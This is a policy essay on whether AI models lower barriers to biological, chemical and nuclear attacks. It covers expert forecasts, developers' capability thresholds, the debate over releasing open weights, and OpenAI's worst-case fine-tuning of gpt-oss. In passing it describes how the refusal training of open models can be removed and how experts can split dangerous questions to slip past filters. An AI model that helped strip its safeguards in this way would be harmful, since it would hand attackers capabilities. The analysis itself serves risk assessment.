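Another approach is to ask people for the overall probability without making them multiply anything. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. It asked them how likely humans are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

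| Situation | Median specialist's estimate, per year | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 4% |

The specialists thus expected that AI of that ability would multiply the risk by five, and that two precautions would remove most of the increase. They seem to have thought that getting expert advice was one of the less likely steps in the chain.

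The median specialist did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the spring of 2025. The risk has not necessarily been 1.5 per cent a year since then. The specialists may have assumed that an AI which passed the test would also be good at helping beginners do laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues' trial did not support that assumption. A test that is easier for AI than experts expected may also be a less reliable sign of danger than they expected.

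The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a broader survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least 100 billion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

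These high figures are not forecasts of mass-casualty attacks. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents. The threshold is also far below a catastrophe, and financial damage alone could meet it.

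The survey asked separately about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed so many people.

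The rapid scenario would change nearly every step in an attack at once, including the physical work that limits today's attackers. But the question covers any AI-related catastrophe, including unintended ones, so the share due to deliberate attacks by ordinary actors could range from almost none to most.

### Probabilities without past cases

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one to which nobody can attach a meaningful number. They distinguish two kinds of probability. The first is based on data, and anyone with the same data can check it. Insurers can price a young man's car insurance this way because many young men have crashed cars. The second expresses an analyst's degree of belief. It has to be consistent with the analyst's other beliefs, but two consistent analysts can still disagree.

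They say that published estimates of the yearly chance of an attack run from one in three billion to more than one in two. Part of that range comes from mixing units, since the low figure is Mueller's for a single attempt and the high one is Allison's for a decade. At Bunn's rate of attempts, the yearly equivalents would be about one in six billion and at least 7 per cent. Their complaint still holds after this correction, because the highest estimate is several hundred million times the lowest.

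History can rule out very high estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. If he had been right, and the risk had stayed the same, the chance of getting through the following nineteen years without one would have been under 2 per cent. It is much harder to use history to distinguish 1 per cent a year from one in a million, and most of the argument about rare catastrophes is over estimates in that range.

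Downes and Hobbs would keep the models but use them to find where experts disagree, and then research those points. Comparing Mueller with Bunn, for example, narrows a dispute about the destruction of a city to the question of how often capable groups get past ordinary obstacles. A study quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) similarly advises looking for conclusions that do not depend much on the exact inputs. The limit set by a scarce material everyone has to share is one such conclusion, while Mueller's one-in-a-million estimate depends a lot on its inputs.

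AI adds a difficulty that nuclear terrorism mostly lacks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot give probabilities to some of the worst harms from AI because nobody has thought of them yet. By contrast, a company testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know how to look for liver damage. A chain model can also miss unforeseen harms, because it covers only the routes its author has imagined. If an AI system found a route with fewer barriers, the model's estimate would leave out the risk from that route.

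Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would repeat the exercise as technology changed. American insurers already do part of this when the government asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Keeping the groups apart is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Having to spell out every step may also reveal several barriers that the author of an easy-sounding plot overlooked. But the underwriters would have no claims data on AI-enabled attacks, so their probabilities would still be degrees of belief, and the method could not show whether Mueller's or Bunn's estimates were closer to the truth.

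## When do AI developers judge that a model gives too much help?

When AI companies decide whether to release a model, they don't know how likely it is to contribute to an attack. Most large companies use capability thresholds instead. A company describes a kind of attacker, a kind of harm and an amount of help, and commits to certain safeguards once a model may be able to give that much help. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help people create dangerous weapons, then the company has to protect it better against misuse and theft.

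Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices" meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must exceed what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

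This threshold makes sense only if novices are held back more by a lack of expert help than by a lack of materials. OpenAI has therefore adopted the expertise view for these weapons, though not completely, since it also tests whether a model can use tools to order materials online.

### The attackers companies have in mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for weapons, which roughly correspond to OpenAI's two.

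| Threshold | Attacker assumed | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can work the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the laboratory work on a biological one |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to get and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
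| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Doing the work of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

A "novice" in these policies is slightly better trained than an ordinary actor, who has no specialist training, so a model could cross either of the lower thresholds and still be of little use to most of the public.

Anthropic makes the plainest claim about barriers, calling scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Its example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. Lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle to a novel weapon than to a known one, because nobody has made the novel one before. But the Soviet programme had experts and still struggled to move production from one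 site to another, so a model that replaced a specialist would not necessarily replace a working organisation.

Anthropic measures this kind of help against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the fixed date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each model were compared only with the last.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers both making and using a weapon, but OpenAI's High threshold mentions only creating a threat. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold in biology and chemistry as unclear about which capability it describes.

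Google DeepMind and Meta describe potential attackers mostly by resources and skill. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected such descriptions from 12 developers' policies as of April 2026. Google DeepMind expected "low to medium resourced actors" to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's descriptions range from small cells of people with low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources. Meta also wants its analysis to account for attackers' costs and their access to restricted materials and laboratories, so its policy allows for the scarcity view more than the others do.

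### Is nuclear risk ranked lower because materials are scarce?

OpenAI comes closest to doing this. Its first framework, in December 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single category. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. It explained that anyone building a nuclear weapon faces significant physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. It added that much of the necessary information is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

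However, OpenAI also wrote that nuclear risks were likely to be of "substantially greater severity" and promised to prioritize research on them for that reason, although it had put them lower on its list for formal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, repeats the explanation about material and secrecy but omits the remark about severity. It says the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

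Of OpenAI's two reasons, the scarcity of materials suggests that a model adds little danger, while secrecy suggests that the company can't find out how much it adds. Neither reason applies well to radiological devices, the only weapons for which Amazon's planning trial found material uplift.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, and the accompanying text doesn't explain the change. Anthropic still has a nuclear safeguard, a classifier for nuclear conversations. The passages Zhang quotes from Google DeepMind and Meta do not rank nuclear risk against the other risks. Of the four companies, only OpenAI cites scarce material in these texts as a reason for treating nuclear risk differently, and it also gives other reasons.

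### Helping novices and helping experts

Helping novices mainly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while helping experts can make the worst possible attack more harmful. OpenAI associates its High level with more frequent terrorist attacks using known threats, and its Critical level with a new threat that could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences against.

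The two risks need different tests. A trial with beginners, such as the one in Massachusetts, shows very little about what a trained team could do with the same model. To learn that, researchers have to find out whether the model gives specialists ideas or solutions they would not have reached themselves, and few people are qualified to judge this.

Beginners and experts also call for different safeguards. A filter on dangerous questions may stop a beginner who has to ask them outright, but an expert can divide the problem into harmless-looking pieces and often has a job that explains the questions. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters so that the filters don't obstruct legitimate scientists. If the FBI was right that the army microbiologist Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker was the sort of person who might have qualified for an exemption.

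An expert who wants help with a known weapon does not fit neatly into either company's scheme. OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three tiers, and its highest tier covers new threats or work that needs no human. This gap matters less once a model passes the threshold for novices, because the safeguards then cover experts too, except any who are exempt. It would matter a good deal if a model helped experts while novices remained stuck, as some specialists who spoke to the New York Times would expect.

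### Which models have reached a threshold?

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of OpenAI's o3 model to reach the High level, according to Fortune (2025). A month later OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, High in biology and chemistry. It called the rating a precaution because it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. OpenAI has since written that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

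A precautionary rating is therefore weak evidence that novices can build weapons. The Massachusetts trial, which was under way when OpenAI announced the rating, was too small to settle the question.

Such ratings partly result from how the tests work. If a model fails a fairly easy written test, it probably can't guide someone through the real task, so the company can rule the danger out. Passing doesn't establish that the model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI points out. Once models pass all the easy tests, the company has to choose between slow, expensive trials with people and a cautious guess. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out its next threshold, according to Zhang. That month David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that existing tests could show that a system was dangerous but not that it was safe.

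In June 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true because a model may save a capable team a lot of work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones.

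Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published its judgement of Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording, which Zhang quotes, covered attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By July the wording referred to a well-resourced team and a model that could take over a leading specialist's role from start to finish. That looks like a harder test to meet, and Mythos 5 might have been a closer call under the old one. The new wording is also more precise, which is a good reason to prefer it.

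### What changes with the attacker

"Low skilled" and "well-resourced" can mean almost anything, so two companies could test similar models, reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the attacker they had in mind. Zhang proposes that developers describe six attributes of the attacker before they start testing:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- infrastructure, such as equipment and facilities
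- money
- time

Few developers describe in detail the attacker their model might help. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all for mass-casualty weapons or for hacking. Magic, which makes AI for programming, gave the most detailed description, but only for a cyberattack. It imagined a talented computer science student with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing.

One of Zhang's examples is the number of tries a tester gives a model on each problem. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem on one try in 50 (an invented figure). If the tester allows five tries and counts any success, the model passes about 10 per cent of the time. With 100 tries, it passes about 87 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the second is relevant only to an attacker who has the time and money for 100 tries and can recognise the one or two good answers. A novice usually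 can't recognise them, so the higher score is a better measure of the danger from experts than from novices.

Participants in the Massachusetts trial had little laboratory experience, eight weeks, no teacher and a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker with the same skills but no laboratory would presumably do worse, and one with an experienced colleague and two years might do much better. A company that reports the result as a finding about "novices" leaves out most of the conditions that produced it.

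How carefully a company guards a model also depends on which attackers it expects. According to Zhang's survey, Google DeepMind reasoned that the people who would gain most help with these weapons were probably less able to steal a model than criminal syndicates or insiders. Anthropic recommends much stronger security for models that could help with novel weapons, because it expects the attackers in that case to have more money and staff. If Google DeepMind were wrong about who gains most, its security could be too weak even if it had measured the model's abilities correctly.

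Zhang's taxonomy is a master's project built from published research, and it does not show that developers who used it would make better decisions. A precise description of an attacker can also be wrong about the next one, but it would at least let outsiders see which attacker a company had tested for.

### Companies that mark their own work

The companies write the thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to top leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. Safeguards and delays cost money, which gives everyone involved a reason to find that a model is below the threshold.

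Developers can also change how much risk they will accept. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It changed its rules in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts. OpenAI may now release a model rated High if it has suitable safeguards, and may relax those safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would relax them only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

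In the same framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company announced that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

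The companies reply partly by citing outside checks and their own openness. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, although that was also its own judgement. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the Trust's approval.

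Their other reply is that no company can solve the problem alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which is about superintelligence and not weapons, similarly complains that the company has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. This reasonably explains why a company might not stop on its own, but it doesn't justify letting companies assess their own models. By preferring outside judges, Anthropic concedes much of the criticism of self-assessment.

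AI developers sometimes follow their own safety rules even when doing so sets them back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it can meet its own safety standards. Those decisions were about whether the company could control the models' behaviour, not about what an attacker might learn from them.

Zhang notes that governments have so far mostly required companies to publish their methods and left the technical choices to them. OpenAI's governance framework (2026), written to explain how the company meets new Californian and European rules, uses a much lower threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks killed fewer people than that. OpenAI still decides for itself what counts as meaningful help to a novice.

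## Does barrier analysis support releasing model weights openly?

The capability thresholds that companies have adopted rest on the assumption that a company can still act once a model crosses one. It can filter the model's answers, suspend suspicious users or withdraw the model from its servers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all these options, and it cannot recall the copies if it later learns that the model is dangerous.

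*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. More people can get them, adapt them and run them on their own equipment, while developers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. These properties bring both benefits and risks. A hospital might choose an open model to keep patient records in the building, but the same privacy would protect someone planning a poisoning.

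Developers train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models and found that open and hosted models refused about equally well, while altered copies failed every time, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The test did not measure whether a person could act on the answers.

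Losing control of a model is dangerous only if the model lowers a barrier that was holding attackers back, and only to the extent that other tools had not already lowered it.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for working out how much risk open models add. The group of 25 included people from Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute such models. The procedure has six steps:

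1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but none of the six could establish on its own that open models had increased the danger. For example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

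The procedure does not always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two examples unrelated to mass-casualty weapons. They judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because hackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and nobody had a good way of stopping them.

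The analysis depends heavily on what the model is compared with in step four. A developer may get three different answers by comparing its model with the internet, with a hosted model and with the open models already in circulation. Zhang observes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Kapoor and colleagues add that analysts should check how well hosted models' safeguards work before using those models as the baseline, rather than assume they are safe.

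Even a complete barrier analysis would not settle whether to release a model. The framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it omits unforeseen dangers and what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reasoned in much the same way in July 2024, after President Biden asked it for advice on open models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models of the time or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, assess it regularly and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to weights.

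President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and left release decisions to developers. Zhang writes that government bodies recognise restriction as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. The NTIA's advice against restrictions has therefore lasted better than the readiness to act that was meant to accompany it. Citing the NTIA's position to support a release today also requires newer evidence, because it was writing about models that had barely helped beginners in the planning exercises of the time.

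### Applying the steps to two weapons

| Step | Nuclear explosion | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An organised group that steals fissile material | One person or a small group with some scientific training |
| Existing risk | Disputed, with no known case of a group having enough material | Disputed, with few deaths so far |
| Existing defences | Guarded sites, police, and states' fear of being traced | Lack of practical skill, some screening of DNA orders, public health services, safeguards on hosted models |
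| Evidence that open models add risk | Expert opinion | Large gains on written tests, no clear gain in the laboratory |
| Ease of defence | States can strengthen a limited number of sites | Harder, with many laboratories and suppliers and slow medical responses |
| Main uncertainty | How well states protect their worst-run sites | Whether better models can supply practical skill |

In the nuclear case, the main defences, such as fences and radiation detectors, work equally well whether attackers use an open model or a hosted one. An open model might help them plan, and its developer would not see the warning signs, but they would still need material from a guarded site. An analyst could therefore badly underestimate the model's technical ability and still be right that releasing it adds little risk.

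Releasing a model's weights openly removes one of the existing defences against a biological attack. A hosted model's filters and account monitoring make it harder for someone with a little training to get months of help, and nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy. The other main defence is the attacker's lack of skill, which a model might partly make up for. Estimates of the model's ability therefore matter far more here than for nuclear weapons, but the evidence for them is poor. The best laboratory trial's results are consistent with a model reducing beginners' success, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

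Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* likewise describes terrorists' experiments with weapons of mass destruction since 2001 as crude and not very lethal, but expects AI and synthetic biology to let them create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not. It gives these warnings more weight than those before the Iraq war, partly because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since industry leaders have their own interests. The better reason is that biology has no equivalent of fissile material to limit the danger if the skill barrier falls.

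A developer could thus be right to dismiss the nuclear risk of a release but not the biological risk, a difference that a single verdict on "weapons of mass destruction" would hide.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers had usually estimated the harm from such a release by measuring how often the published version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after altering the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

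OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is far more capable than an ordinary actor. OpenAI wanted an upper limit, so that if even this attacker's version of the model fell short of a threshold, versions made by less capable people probably would too.

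The biology tests compared the altered model with OpenAI's hosted o3 and three open Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
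| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The altered model also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. OpenAI also found that, on most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the version it published.

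OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same treatment, so Wallace and colleagues probably underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. If so, gpt-oss added even less risk than the table suggests, but the models already in circulation were more dangerous than anyone had measured.

The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High level, but o3 had also outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. The gpt-oss tests included no novices, so they didn't measure whether such scores matter in practice. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, its testing was much more demanding than counting refusals, and other developers of open models could copy it.

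Filtering a model's training data is a safeguard that remains after its weights are published, but Wallace and colleagues found little sign that it had worked in one OpenAI model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of certain biological material in the training data, hoping the model would learn less of what an attacker needs, yet its biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Halving is a mild measure, and removing nearly all of the material might do more.

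In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper recommends filtering out a lot of hazardous biology, and accepts that this would make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. He says a model that can help with harmless virology experiments can probably help with harmful ones too, so no developer can maximize usefulness and minimize risk at the same time.

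### A lead of about four months

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best hosted ones. Casper puts the gap at about six months, while Zhang cites an older Epoch estimate of six months to a year. These figures describe general ability, so the gap in biology could be wider or narrower.

Past releases fit the shorter estimate fairly well. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by August anyone could download a model that, after heavy retraining, matched o3 on average in SecureBio's tests. GPT-5 also came out in August, and Zhang reports that an open model DeepSeek published in December scored higher than GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks.

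A safeguard that exists only on hosted models therefore delays access to a given ability by a few months. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for help with known weapons. If a lag of four to six months held in biology, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and March 2027. An attacker could then use that model instead of Claude, even though Anthropic's filters would still be working.

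The lag is also short compared with the time it takes to find out whether a model is dangerous. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and by then open models had probably caught up with most of the models used in it. If the trial had found a large effect, it would have been too late to keep models with that level of ability from being openly available.

A few months' delay can still be useful, especially against hacking, because software companies can repair many flaws in that time. It helps less in biology, where a new vaccine has to go through trials and reach millions of people. Hosted safeguards also cover the most capable models, which are the most likely to give help that nobody could get before. These safeguards can also reveal a careless attacker who doesn't think to switch to an open model.

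The gap depends on what developers choose to publish. If the companies behind the best open models withheld the weights of models that reached a given level of biological ability, safeguards on hosted models would stay effective for longer.

### The arguments for release

One of the main arguments for open models is that they help research. Outsiders need the weights to study how a model works internally. A downloaded copy also stays the same, while hosted models sometimes change in the middle of an uplift trial or disappear before anyone can repeat it. Open models would therefore improve the evidence about how dangerous models are. Opponents reply that a company can give selected researchers access without releasing the model to everyone, but then the company decides who studies its model.

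Supporters also argue that a handful of companies should not decide what AI may do. Kapoor and colleagues say that open models spread this power and help smaller firms compete, though they don't claim that the effect is unlimited. The computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars at early 2024 prices, so few organisations could train such a model, and open models don't reduce the control held by the few companies that make the chips. Many of the benefits would remain if developers published only models without hazardous biological ability. This is difficult because, as Casper describes, ability in biology serves both beneficial and harmful purposes.

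Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. More people can look for weaknesses, and a poor country's laboratory can use a capable model without depending on a foreign company. Zhang doubts that this advantage will last in computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness that defenders have missed. He cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly expect attackers to benefit more in the short term. In biology, defenders have laboratories and money and don't need to hide, so the same advice should help them more than it helps attackers. But they may get that help from hosted models anyway, and a terrorist is more likely than a vaccine researcher to need a model that nobody can monitor.

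The argument for open release closest to barrier analysis is that attackers with an open model would still lack materials, manual skill and a reliable organisation. Nearly all the beginners in Hong's trial failed, even with a working laboratory. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Dynamite, invented in 1867, helped make modern terrorism possible.

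An open model has nearly all of those qualities, while a biological weapon has few. The same preference therefore suggests that terrorists will use open models, probably for conventional attacks at first. The barriers would also have to stay high for as long as anyone could use the model. Laboratory automation might lower the barriers after release, when the developer could no longer respond.

### The arguments for restraint

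A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but it can reverse a decision to withhold them. When the evidence is poor, this is a good reason to wait for more, particularly if the possible harm is a pandemic.

Supporters of release answer that the damage from a mistake is also limited, because better models soon replace old ones. If a rival would have published an equally capable model four months later, an early release brings the danger forward by four months. This is correct as long as the rival would have published anyway. But every developer can say the same about the next one, and if they all act on this reasoning, together they bring about the releases that each assumed would happen anyway.

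Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten open models makes an attack 10 per cent more likely than it was after the previous release. Each increase looks unimportant, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. A developer that compares its model only with other open models will miss this. OpenAI's High level avoids the problem because its baseline is fixed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against that level and also compared it with rival models. The two tests gave the same result in 2025. Their results will differ once somebody publishes a model above the High level, because every similar model after that will add little to what is available but still be dangerous.

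Supporters of open release can reply that one company's restraint does not reduce the total risk if others keep releasing weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba don't follow OpenAI's thresholds, and an American company that stopped releasing weights might just lose its users to them. This is a serious objection to acting alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement among the leading developers or their governments. It is also weaker for whichever company has the best open model, because that company's next release would make new capabilities available.

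Finally, capability keeps rising, so evidence that one generation of models is harmless cannot justify releasing the next. The planning exercises of early 2024 found no significant effect, while those of 2025 and 2026 found some. Sceptics can point out that developers have overestimated the danger before. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and published it in November after seeing no strong evidence of any. But that case is a poor guide to models that answer virologists' questions better than virologists do, because GPT-2 struggled to stay on one subject for a page.

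On balance, publishing a model is easy to defend if it stays clearly below a fixed threshold for helping novices, even after a determined attempt to make it dangerous. As far as OpenAI could tell, gpt-oss met that test. Publishing a model above the threshold because similar models are already available is much harder to defend, since that argument would justify any level of danger as long as developers reached it gradually.

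### Predicting the first attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues) on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and work backwards to the causes. The paper presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack using AI might occur.

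The paper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected hosted one. A developer that controls access to its model can combine refusals, filters and user monitoring, and he considers the best versions of these safeguards quite strong, though not perfect.

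An attack carried out with the help of a well-protected hosted model would count against this prediction. Some other attacks would be hard to check against it, because running a model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. Investigators would have to find the computer, or the attacker would have to say what he had used. The prediction also covers many models, so it could come true without showing that open release was the main problem.

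Casper also thinks an open model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, a date that makes this expectation easier to test. He expects such a model to disrupt computer security for a period.

He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, on which there is less open research. He mentions an attack in India whose perpetrators had asked models about making a poison, and concludes that models have some ability but that nobody knows how much they could do if someone used them as effectively as possible. He still thinks a major event of some kind will happen eventually and that there are credible risks within a year or two, if not already.

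Because the definition includes financial damage, the first major event could be a cyberattack that kills nobody. Such an attack would confirm some worries about open models, but it would not be evidence that AI had brought biological or nuclear weapons within reach, since a cyberattack needs neither a laboratory nor scarce materials.

### Guarding materials instead of models

Even if a published model cannot be made safe again, governments can still protect the things an attacker needs after getting its advice. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger measures might be available at later steps. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who claim no expertise in AI, makes a similar point about technological risks in general. It argues that new dangers usually resemble old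 ones more than people admit, and that the necessary remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping.

Supporters of open release and supporters of restraint both have reasons to want physical controls. These controls make open release safer because they work whichever model an attacker uses. They also matter to supporters of restraint, because hosted safeguards lose much of their value within months and nobody can recall models already published. The two sides disagree about whether physical controls are enough.

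Fissile material is the best place for such a control, because the stocks are few and an attacker has no substitute. An international convention, which governments strengthened in 2016, obliges its members to protect nuclear material in use, storage and transport, but leaves most of the details to each country. Leaders also promised improvements at four summits, the last of them in the same year. The recent fall in the American and Russian security scores suggests that governments are neglecting the protection of fissile material, on which the strongest argument for relaxing controls on AI in the nuclear domain depends.

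Chemical controls predate chatbots and are spread over many more businesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare certain industrial activities, accept inspections of them, and restrict trade in some precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Because factories need many of the same substances, governments rely on licences, records and suppliers who report odd orders. The United States had a separate programme for security at chemical sites, but Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023 and had not restored it two years later.

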